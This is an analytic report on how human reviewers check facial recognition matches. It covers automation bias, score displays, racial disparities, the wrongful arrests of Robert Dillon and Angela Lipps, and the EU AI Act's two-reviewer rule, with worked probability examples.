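If reviewers knew how certain each of the system's answers was, they might defer to the confident ones and scrutinise the doubtful ones. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues tested this in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), using 160 pairs of men's faces chosen to match the ethnic make-up of London: 54% white, 21% Asian, 14% Black and 11% mixed or other. Only 16 pairs (10%) showed different people. The participants lived in London, and fewer than half described themselves as white.

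Participants judged each pair alone and then again with help from a real system. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The system classified every pair correctly, and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but no participant reached 100% accuracy.

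People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" used a more lenient criterion than people who saw scores, even when they judged a pair before seeing the system's answer. Most of this difference appeared within the first 40 pairs. People who saw only the label changed their confidence by about the same amount whether the pair was easy or borderline for the system. People who saw scores changed their minds less when the score was near the threshold.

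Mueller and colleagues say that the bare answers biased people towards "match", and recommend always showing the score. In their third experiment, another 111 people judged the same pairs without any computer, and their criterion was not significantly different from that of the group with bare answers. People may instead have become lenient simply because nine out of ten pairs matched, and seeing the scores may have limited this. Both explanations favour showing scores, but if the second is right, the bare answers did not make people more lenient.

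The experiment could not show whether scores help people catch the system's errors, because the system made none. *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a real system that was about 93% accurate and kept its mistakes. In one of the paper's experiments, 75 people in Germany saw the system's answer, "match" or "mismatch", either alone or with a similarity percentage. The percentages raised overall accuracy by about one point, entirely on pairs the system had got right. They did not help people reject the system's errors, even though the scores for those errors mostly lay close to the threshold between the two answers. They also made people more certain of their decisions.

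The two results may not conflict. Mueller and colleagues showed the score in place of an answer, so participants had to interpret it. Kokje and colleagues showed a score and an answer together, and suggest that the score mainly makes the answer more convincing. Carragher and Hancock also showed both, and found that the scores made no significant difference to how much people improved.

Police searches add a ranking to the score. Italian police use a system called SARI, which returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, ordered from most to least similar and each with a similarity percentage. Officers sometimes receive instructions to disregard the percentages. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, asked 180 untrained people to study a face for five seconds and then look for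 it in lists of 50. They could open a side-by-side comparison whenever they wanted. Half of the lists did not contain the person, and people wrongly chose someone from those lists at these rates:

| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages and an instruction to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of faces | 31% | 30% | 22% |
| Four in a column | 39% | 41% | 46% |
| One at a time | 24% | 44% | 52% |

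The percentages had no significant effect overall, despite the alarming figures in the bottom row, and the apparent variation in their effect between layouts was not significant either (p = 0.08). Each figure in the table comes from only 20 people. SARI's operators also choose between viewing four and eight faces at a time, so they do not use the layout in which percentages seemed to do most harm. Stewart and Kukucka had similarly found that scores affected how alike two faces looked but not whom people chose. The layout did make a significant difference. People wrongly chose someone from 28% of these lists when they saw a grid and from 41% when they saw four faces in a column.

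Telling people to ignore the percentages did not improve their accuracy. When they viewed faces one at a time, the instruction led them to open more side-by-side comparisons, an average of 47 over the ten lists compared with 27 when there were no percentages. Naser and colleagues think the effort of suppressing the numbers may have caused unhelpful checking. Telling reviewers to disregard something on the screen is a weak safeguard, as Fysh and Bindemann's first version also suggests.

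Naser and colleagues did not vary the order of the faces, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of ranking. A fingerprint study by Dror and colleagues (2012) is better evidence. They gave 23 examiners computer-generated candidate lists as part of the examiners' normal casework, after changing where the matching print appeared. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down. The position of the matching print also affected how often they failed to identify it.

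Looking most closely at the top of a list is usually sensible because the best candidate tends to be there. It becomes risky when the wanted person is not in the database and a stranger is ranked first. The examiners in this experiment were professionals doing familiar work, so the effect of rank is not limited to students and online volunteers.

### Whether deference leaves less room for prejudice

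A reviewer who copied every answer from the system could not act on a prejudice but would pass on every error. The invented example of groups A and B illustrates what happens when the answer only partly sways reviewers. The system produces 10 false matches in group A and 50 in group B, and reviewers who see no answer accept 10% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B. If displaying "same" moves the reviewers' cut-off half a standard deviation towards acceptance, close to the effect in Fysh and Bindemann's second version, they accept about 22% and 37%.

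| Reviewers | False matches left in A | False matches left in B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| See no answer | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Defer equally for both groups | 2.2 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| Defer only for group B | 1 | 18.3 | 18 |
| Copy every answer | 10 | 50 | 5 |

Equal deference reduces the effect of the reviewers' bias and moves the ratio towards the software's own ratio of five, but it nearly doubles the total number of false matches. Selective deference produces a worse ratio and more false matches than showing no answer. It would occur if, for example, reviewers readily accepted a match between a robber and a young Black man because it fitted a stereotype, but scrutinised the same answer about a white man.

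The largest test of these possibilities comes from recruitment and lending. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and Charisi, 2025) describes an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

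Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in a conference paper on the experiment that professionals were equally likely to follow the generic system and the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission's own researchers, adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in final decisions but did not remove the influence of people's existing biases. In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

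These results support part of the case for deference. A fair system made decisions fairer, so advice can offset some human bias. But the professionals did not filter out discriminatory advice, and they still acted on their own preferences when the advice was fair. Bias from both the reviewer and the system can therefore affect the same decision.

Following two systems equally often also does not mean that overseers followed either one often. An earlier summary by EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", and they could have ignored most of the advice from both systems at the same rate. Equal rates do not rule out selective deference either. A recruiter could follow the discriminatory system mainly when it favoured men, follow the fair system for other reasons, and end up agreeing with each equally often.

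Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested directly for selective deference, which they called "selective adherence", in experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. In one, participants followed advice more readily when it agreed with a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The source of the label had likewise not mattered to Howard and colleagues' volunteers. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show the pattern. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and the researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

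These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in face matching. A recruiter chooses between applicants who may all be suitable, and can act on a preference without making a factual mistake. Whether two photographs show the same person is a factual question, and the reviewer can compare them on screen. Stereotypes should therefore have less influence when the faces are clearly different, though perhaps not when they are close lookalikes.

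The failure to filter out a discriminatory system's advice probably carries over to police reviewers. Discrimination of this kind is a pattern across many decisions, and someone who handles one application at a time may never see it. Police reviewers likewise handle one search at a time, so even a careful one could reject some false matches of Black people and accept others without noticing that the software was producing too many of them. This weakens the police forces' argument that human operators would make up for the racial bias in their software.

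### Unequal deference without a stereotype

Reviewers could also defer more for one racial group because they find its faces harder to compare. Mueller and colleagues cite a finding by Barragan and colleagues that a system's answers swayed people more when the faces were masked. Carragher and Hancock found that correct answers from a system raised accuracy most on the pairs that people had found hardest, although those pairs also had the most room for improvement. A white reviewer who finds two Asian faces harder to tell apart than two white ones may therefore give more weight to the system's answer of "same" for the Asian pair. The other-race effect would then make the reviewer's own comparison less reliable and also make the reviewer rely more on the software.

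Howard and colleagues found that labels affected volunteers of different races in much the same way. Black volunteers were the largest group, so deference does not appear to be limited to white reviewers. But this finding concerns the reviewer's race, and selective deference also depends on the race of the face. Mueller and colleagues used an ethnically mixed set of faces but combined them in their main analysis, and their system made no mistakes, so reviewers had no wrong answers to defer to.

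Kokje and colleagues came closer to the situation this report examines. Nearly all their participants were white, and the study used equal numbers of white and Arab faces. The system made 14 errors, 11 of them on pairs of Arab faces. In the first experiment, participants did 19% better on pairs the system got right than on pairs it got wrong, which the researchers interpret as overreliance on its answers.

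Overreliance probably explains some of that gap, but pairs that software gets wrong also tend to be harder for people, regardless of what the screen shows. Most of these pairs also showed Arab faces to white participants, so the other-race effect may have contributed. Each pair in that experiment appeared without an answer for a quarter of the participants, so comparing responses to the same pair with and without the system's answer would help separate deference from difficulty. However, only six of the system's errors were false matches, four with Arab faces and two with white ones, which is too few to show whether people deferred more for one group than for the other.

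## Choosing whom to search for and acting on a match

In studies of reviewers, researchers choose which faces the reviewers see. In police work, the faces depend on which crimes officers investigate, whose photographs they hold and where they put their cameras. Even a perfectly fair reviewer can only accept or reject the people who appear as a result, and often has no say in what officers do next.

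### Who can be falsely matched

British police search photographs taken on arrest, so anyone they falsely match has been arrested before, sometimes wrongfully. Alvi Choudhury was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Suppose police hold photographs of one in ten people in group A and three in ten in group B. An innocent person in group B is then three times as likely to be at risk of a false match, however good the software or the reviewer is.

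According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a wrongful arrest case, Florida's FACES system held over 38.5 million images in 2022, including driving licence photographs as well as mugshots, and at least 196 law enforcement agencies could use it. Clearview AI, a private company, searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. A database of drivers or internet users depends less on whom the police have arrested, but it exposes far more people to a possible false match and contains closer lookalikes.

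In live facial recognition, the watchlist and the camera site matter too. A false alert needs a passer-by and a person on the watchlist who resemble each other, and they usually belong to the same demographic group. So the expected number of false alerts in a group is roughly

passers-by in the group × people in the group on the watchlist × chance of a false match per comparison

The examples below use invented numbers. They assume a one-in-a-million chance of a false match between two people in the same group and ignore false matches between groups. Each example has 10,000 passers-by and 1,000 people on the watchlist.

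| Deployment | Passers-by (A / B) | Watchlist (A / B) | False alerts (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 8,000 / 2,000 | 800 / 200 | 6.4 / 0.4 |
| Second site, same watchlist | 4,000 / 6,000 | 800 / 200 | 3.2 / 1.2 |
| Second site, new watchlist | 4,000 / 6,000 | 600 / 400 | 2.4 / 2.4 |

Group B's false alerts rise sixfold even though the software has not changed. An officer who rejects half of all false alerts will halve every figure in the last column, but Group B's will still rise sixfold.

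None of this shows that the police acted from prejudice. They may have moved the cameras because many wanted people pass through the second site, or because they expected trouble from the people who live there. The alerts would look the same in either case. Telling the two apart would require the force's reasons for choosing the site and a list of similar places it did not choose.

### Who becomes a suspect

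Psychologists have had a similar argument about eyewitnesses. Mistaken identification played a part in 69% of the American cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person, and 65% of misidentified people who were later cleared were Black. The usual explanation is the other-race effect. Jones, Katzman and Kovera reject it as insufficient in *Phenotypic mismatch between suspects and fillers but not phenotypic bias* (2024), for three reasons:

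- Crimes in which victim and offender are of the same race are five times as common as crimes in which they are not.
- The other-race effect is small compared with the racial disparity among people cleared after a conviction.
- A 2023 meta-analysis by Katzman and Kovera found that both white and Black participants were better at telling white faces apart than Black ones.

The first reason applies less to biometric review than to eyewitnesses, because a reviewer's race depends on whom the police employ rather than on the crime. In a mostly white force, a white officer may check the match even when victim and offender are both Black. The five-to-one figure also covers all crime, and crimes that lead to disputed identifications may differ, since a victim who knows the offender rarely needs a line-up.

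The third reason counts against an *own-race* advantage, but perception could still be a cause. If everyone finds Black faces harder to tell apart, Black suspects are at greater risk of being misidentified by witnesses of every race. Alternatively, the researchers' particular photographs of Black people may have been harder to tell apart, as can happen in matching experiments.

In their 2023 article, *Potential causes of racial disparities in wrongful convictions based on mistaken identifications*, Katzman and Kovera considered a different cause, which they call evidence-based suspicion. This is the strength of the evidence police have against someone before they show a witness that person's photograph. If officers need less evidence to suspect a Black person, more of the Black suspects they put in line-ups will be innocent.

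A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, regardless of race. Police hold 100 line-ups for each of two racial groups, A and B. They wait for good evidence in group A, so 80 of the suspects are guilty, but they act on hunches in group B, so only 40 of the suspects are guilty.

| | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Share of picks that are wrong |
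|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 2 | 4% |
| Group B | 24 | 6 | 20% |

Witnesses who are equally good with both groups pick out three times as many innocent people in group B as in group A. An other-race effect as large as the one in memory research, where false alarms are 1.5 times as common, would raise the number of innocent people picked out in group A only from two to three.

The calculation shows only that weak suspicion could outweigh the other-race effect. The three reasons that Jones and colleagues give are all arguments against the other-race effect, so they don't establish weak suspicion as the explanation. Direct evidence would have to come from police files showing what officers knew before each line-up, for both guilty and innocent suspects of every race. Exoneration cases are a poor substitute because they include only proven mistakes.

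A face search is an extreme case of weak suspicion. Before the search, police may have no reason to connect a candidate with the crime, in which case resemblance is the only evidence.

### What officers do with live alerts

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray watched officers use live facial recognition at six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers judged 16 not credible and 26 credible. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The system had misidentified 14 of the people stopped and correctly identified eight.

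Officers dismissed more than a third of the system's alerts, so they did not simply obey it. But most of the people they stopped were not the people they wanted. If all 16 dismissed alerts were false, officers stopped or tried to stop about half of the people the system had wrongly flagged. The figure is 14 of 30 if the four people lost in the crowd were correct matches, and 18 of 34 if they were not. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to act.

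The trials also produced errors that comparing faces could not have caught. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so officers stopped people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. Both the system and the reviewer had identified these people correctly.

Fussey later joined Bethan Davies and Martin Innes, who had studied the South Wales trials, to write *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing* (2021). They preferred "assisted" to "automated" because officers' discretion shaped what the technology did. The system also affected whom officers found suspicious, by giving them a reason to look for something wrong with a passer-by they might never have noticed.

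The software has improved greatly since then. But in the year to September 2025, officers still stopped six of the ten people whom the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged, about the same proportion as in the trials. Neither set of figures can show whether officers treat alerts about Black people differently.

A street stop at least gives an innocent person an immediate chance to correct a mistaken match. After a retrospective search, the person may not learn of the match until officers arrive to arrest them, so the checks between the match and the arrest matter far more.

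### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. He left after she refused and called her mother. Police arrested Robert Dillon for this in August 2024. Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never visited Jacksonville Beach.

The ACLU's complaint describes the investigation from Dillon's side, and no court has tested that account yet. The lawyers make several of the claims "upon information and belief", meaning they believe them to be true but do not yet have proof.

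An officer used a phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent pictures of him to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through facial recognition software. According to Jacksonville Today (2026), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, operated that software. The investigator's notes record the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon.

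That figure was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. Even if only one stranger in a million reached a given score, a search of 38.5 million images would find about 38 strangers' images that did. The lawyers say the sergeant did not tell the investigator how many candidates the search had returned or how the others had scored.

The investigator did check the match visually. Dillon recalls him saying on the phone that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was "convinced it was you". Dillon told the investigator where he lived and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, and offered to cooperate.

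| Who | What they checked | What they skipped, according to Dillon's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's sergeant | Ran the images through the software | Image quality; a second opinion on the result |
| Lead investigator | Compared the mugshot with the footage; rang Dillon; asked for number-plate records | The scar; Dillon's travel; mobile order and payment records; older footage of the suspect |
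| Officer running the line-up | Showed the restaurant manager six photographs | Nobody showed any photographs to the girl |
| Police supervisors | None of the steps in the case | The search result, the line-up and the warrant application |
| Judge | Read the application and signed the warrant | The application left out the denial, the number-plate result and the poor quality of the images |

The most useful clue, available before anyone ran a search, was the manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. The restaurant might therefore have had better pictures of him from earlier visits. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so he was unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. The warrant application mentioned neither the manager's statement nor the distance.

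The number-plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the day of the incident. This did not prove that he was elsewhere, since he could have travelled another way or missed the readers. But the investigator had asked for the check himself, and he left out the result when it didn't support the match. The inquiry was then inactive for about six months before he applied for the warrant.

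Dillon spent a night in jail and had to pledge his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October 2024. Jacksonville Beach police have said only that the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go forward with a warrant. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had supplied the match, said "that's not how it works" about a case resting on a facial recognition hit.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

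In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. On 14 July, police arrested Angela Lipps, 50, in Tennessee, over 1,000 miles away. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, which returned "a potential suspect with similar features". They passed this on to Fargo, where detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs too. The detectives also assumed that the card was the one used in their own case on 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

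| Who | What they checked | What they skipped |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo police | Searched with the photograph on a fake card | Searching with the surveillance photographs |
| Fargo detective | Compared the footage with Lipps's social media and driving licence photographs | Sending the footage to the state's trained search centre; contacting Lipps; establishing where she had been |
| Judge | Signed a warrant on 1 July | It is unclear what evidence the judge had apart from the resemblance |

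Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports the detective's comparison. He wrote in court documents that Lipps matched the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. Her lawyers dispute this, claiming that her build, face and tattoos were all different from those of the woman in the footage, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

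Even a perfect match to the photograph on the forged card would have been weak evidence of who took the money, because the photograph on a forged card may not show the person carrying it. Someone also had to compare Lipps with the woman at the bank. The detective did this, but he was looking for a resemblance to a person the software had already identified, and in experiments people become more willing to accept a match under such conditions.

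Lipps's bank records eventually showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors and police agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day after more than five months in custody. The false match may not explain all of that time, because Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

Fargo's police chief admitted to "a couple of errors" but did not apologise. The court dismissed the charges, but prosecutors can bring them again, and the chief said police still did not know who was involved. After officers finally sent the surveillance photographs to the state centre, it identified other possible suspects. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that the force now requires a commander's approval for searches and has stopped using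 other departments' systems.

Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

### Why a line-up does not independently confirm a match

The evidence against Dillon that looked strongest came from the restaurant manager. Two months after the incident, an officer showed her six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

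Dillon's lawyers argue that the witness's choice only repeated the software's mistake. The software looks for the face most like the offender's, so if it finds the wrong man, he will be a lookalike. Police then surround his photograph with *fillers*, people they know to be innocent and choose for their resemblance to the lookalike. The fillers may look quite like him, but they will usually look less like the offender than he does. A witness who remembers the offender accurately will be drawn to the lookalike because of the same resemblance that led the software to select him.

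Two pieces of evidence support each other only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, as before, that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, participants picked an innocent lookalike 8% of the time when software had found him among 500 photographs, and 20% when it had found him among 24,000. A guilty suspect would then be 7.5 times as likely to be picked as an innocent one with the smaller database, but only three times as likely with the larger one. The Florida database is over a thousand times larger than that, so the ratio there may be even lower.

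A pick from such a line-up is therefore weak evidence, though not quite worthless. The manager could have remembered something the software missed, and if she had rejected all six photographs, that would have been a good reason to doubt the match. But the warrant application described Dillon as "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which made her choice sound like separate confirmation.

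Her confidence is still surprising, because she had seen the suspect several times and people are much better at recognising faces they know. Perhaps she knew him only slightly, or seeing the photographs together encouraged her to choose the closest match. She had also been busy on the night and had not seen everything he did.

Fillers can also make a line-up unfair in another way. Jones and colleagues showed participants a video of a mock crime by a Black man and then a set of photographs. Participants picked the suspect more often, whether he was guilty or innocent, if the fillers did not share his type of features. They did not pick suspects with more typically African features more often than other Black suspects. Poorly chosen fillers can move choices from the fillers to the suspect without making witnesses more eager to choose someone or worse at remembering, so measures of sensitivity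 and criterion would miss the problem.

Police can avoid that fault by choosing fillers with similar features, but a lookalike can still resemble the offender more than any of the fillers do. Choosing fillers who resemble the man in the footage would help more, though it may be hard to find five who look as much like him as the best match from millions of photographs.

Evidence that does not depend on a face, such as order records, phone locations and bank transactions, is better confirmation. It can be wrong, but not because two people look alike. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a facial recognition result followed by a photo line-up. Fargo's detective compared body type and hairstyle as well as faces, but this was hardly better, since many women share both.

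### Prejudice or poor investigation

Neither case offers much evidence of racial prejudice. The Jacksonville Beach suspect was a white man, and Dillon's lawyers blame poor training, a lack of supervision and a determination to confirm the match. ABC News reports that Lipps's suit alleges false arrest, malicious prosecution and inadequate training. The two cases show that human checks can fail badly without any racial motive.

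After Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, over a carjacking, the city's police chief likewise blamed investigative lapses rather than the software, as Michigan Public reported in *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). He was right that officers should have caught the error, but the software contributed to the arrest, because without the false match they would have had no reason to suspect her. If several forces make the same mistake, it is hard to blame only the individual detectives. Jacksonville Beach's written policy required officers to make their "own identity determination" but did not explain how. An officer could easily have thought a line-up was enough.

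Poor investigation can harm racial groups unequally even when officers are equally careless with everyone. They will arrest more innocent people from whichever group the software misidentifies more often.

Showing prejudice would require evidence that officers treated similar cases differently, for example by checking alibis for white suspects but not for Black ones, or by applying for warrants against Black suspects on lower-quality images. An officer's messages or remarks could also reveal a motive. Comparing case files would be more informative than asking officers, who may not know why they found one match convincing and another not. A large enough sample could also show whether matches to Black people more often turned out to be wrong after an arrest, although software that is less accurate on Black faces could produce the same result.

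### Why the known cases give no error rate

In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect facial recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The true total is almost certainly higher. The complaint's list of names omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2024. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported another Jacksonville case.

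Wrongful arrests can take years to come to light. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public in April 2026. Other cases may never come to light, because the person pleads guilty or is content when prosecutors drop the charges.

Calculating an error rate also requires a denominator, which here is the number of people police arrested after a match. The number of searches would not work, because many searches produce no suspect. Fifteen wrongful arrests out of 1,500 would be a rate of 1%, while 15 out of 150,000 would be 0.01%. If only one wrongful arrest in ten becomes known, the true rates would be ten times as high.

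The cases also cannot show how well human review works. When a reviewer rejects a false match, or a witness says that none of the photographs shows the offender, there is usually no arrest or lawsuit. Every known wrongful arrest is by definition one in which the checks failed, so even an excellent safeguard would appear in these cases only when it failed. For the same reason, the high share of cases with a line-up does not show how often line-ups mislead the police.

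Six of the first people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face recognition match, Michael Oliver, Robert Williams, Nijeer Parks, Alonzo Sawyer, Randal Reid and Porcha Woodruff, are all Black. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could come from the software, the photograph databases, the choice of suspects, the reviewers or a mixture of these. Separating these causes would require records by race at every step from the search to the arrest.

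## Requiring two people to confirm a match

Before Fargo police arrested Angela Lipps, one detective had compared her photographs with the woman in the bank's footage. A second person might have disagreed. The European Union legally requires two people to confirm a match for some uses of biometric identification, and a New Zealand supermarket company tried the same approach in 25 of its stores. The protection this gives depends largely on how often both people make the same mistake.

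### The rule in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Its fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on such an identification until two or more people have "separately" checked it and agreed that it is right. Each of them must have the skills, training and authority for the task.

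The Act defines biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with the data of people in a database. The rule can therefore cover a live alert or a search of stored photographs, but not a passport gate that compares a traveller with a single document.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police are exempt only if a law exempts them, but governments can use this exception to remove the safeguard where a false match may lead to detention. A supermarket cannot use the exception, so its matches still need two people to confirm them.

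The Act's preamble explains the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match, but adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, both people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate checks. Two colleagues on the same shift could therefore confirm a match. The word "separately" suggests that each must make their own comparison, but the text does not expressly forbid the second from knowing what the first decided.

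Article 14 also does not specify what happens when the two reviewers disagree. An organisation could apparently keep asking more people until two had confirmed the match. If five people each have an independent 20% chance of accepting a particular false match, the chance that at least two accept it is about 26%, compared with 20% for a single reviewer.

None of these duties applies yet, because a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date for the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027, according to both the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The Omnibus did not change the wording of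 the two-person rule.

### A law that names one bias

Article 14 also requires the provider, the company that supplies a system, to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they found little in the law's history to explain the choice.

Article 14 does not mention reviewers' prejudice, the other-race effect or the influence of irrelevant case information. It does aim to protect fundamental rights, which Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* include the right not to suffer discrimination. But their argument is mainly about people correcting a biased system. The Act gives reviewers that job without directly addressing the possibility that reviewers may themselves discriminate.

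A broader duty in Article 26 might fill part of the gap. It requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to choose reviewers with the necessary competence and training. A court or regulator could decide that someone who regularly confuses Black faces is not competent to check matches between them. Ordinary discrimination law also applies. Neither specifically requires employers to test for these problems, whereas the Act explicitly warns about automation bias.

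Even that warning may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as merely a duty to add a notice to the instructions. A provider can design the screen, but the deployer decides whom to employ and how many matches each reviewer must check in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that measures should actually reduce the bias. Corrêa and colleagues make the related criticism that the provider chooses most of the technical safeguards but may not know where or on whom the deployer will use the system, and that the Act doesn't expressly require the two to work together before use begins.

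It would also be hard to prove that a reviewer had deferred to the system in a particular case, since a wrong answer can have many causes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of review, including when people made their decisions. The logs might help with this. If the second confirmation regularly came two seconds after the first, it would be hard to believe that the second person had compared the faces carefully.

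### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose each of two reviewers accepts a false match with probability p. The correlation between their decisions, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is 0 if one answer gives no clue to the other and 1 if the answers are always the same. The chance that both accept the false match is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers would make the mistake if their errors were independent. The second is the extra chance from their tendency to make it together. So once the first reviewer has accepted a false match, the second accepts it with probability p + ρ(1 − p).

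The same formula gives the share of true matches that both people confirm. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers confirmed 67% of a deliberately difficult set of true matches. The table is based on that figure, a 20% chance of accepting a false match, and the assumption that the correlation is the same for true and false matches.

| Correlation (ρ) | Second accepts a false match after the first has | Both accept a false match | Both confirm a true match |
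|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 67% |

Two independent reviewers would cut false acceptances by four fifths, but would also fail to confirm more than half of the true matches. If the reviewers' decisions had a correlation of 1, adding the second reviewer would increase wages without changing the results.

Some of the benefit in the first two rows comes from making it harder to confirm a match, which one stricter reviewer could do alone. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a single reviewer of the same ability, strict enough to accept only 4% of false matches, would confirm about 32% of true ones. Two independent reviewers who together accept the same share of false matches confirm 45%, so the second person adds information. At a correlation of 0.5, this advantage almost disappears. The pair confirms 56% of true matches and accepts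 12% of false ones, while one reviewer strict enough to accept the same 12% would confirm about 54%.

An organisation could reduce the number of missed matches by asking a third person whenever the first two disagree. If the three reviewers judge independently and the majority decides, about 10% of false matches would get through and about 75% of true matches would be confirmed, both better than with a single reviewer. But more than twice as many false matches would get through as under a strict rule that the first two must agree. A police force about to arrest someone might reasonably prefer the strict rule, while a shop deciding whether to watch a customer might not.

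### Why two people make the same mistake

Two reviewers can make the same mistakes without ever speaking to each other, because they look at the same faces. Suppose four fifths of false matches are easy, and each reviewer accepts 5% of them. The remaining fifth are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 80% of those. Each reviewer still accepts 20% of false matches overall. But both reviewers accept about 13% of all the false matches, because the close lookalikes fool most people. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.56, even though neither reviewer has influenced the other.

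This limits what separate checks can achieve after a search of a large database, where the false candidates are often close lookalikes. Both the FBI's examiners and the court's independent expert wrongly identified Mayfield's fingerprint as a match.

A shared background can make the problem worse. Two reviewers who grew up seeing the same kinds of faces may rely on the same features and overlook the same differences. If they hold the same stereotype, they may also be too quick to accept the same candidates as matches. A second reviewer with different experience could still struggle with the same pair of faces as the first, but would be more likely to find different pairs difficult.

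Irrelevant information, such as a criminal record on the screen, can make each reviewer more willing to accept a match, whether or not their errors are strongly correlated. In the earlier example, a reviewer accepted 20% of false matches when no record was shown and 34% when one was. Two such reviewers, working independently, would both accept 4% of false matches without a record shown and about 12% with one. The second reviewer lowers the risk for everybody, but a person with a record faces nearly three times the risk of a person without one, up from 1.7 times with a single reviewer.

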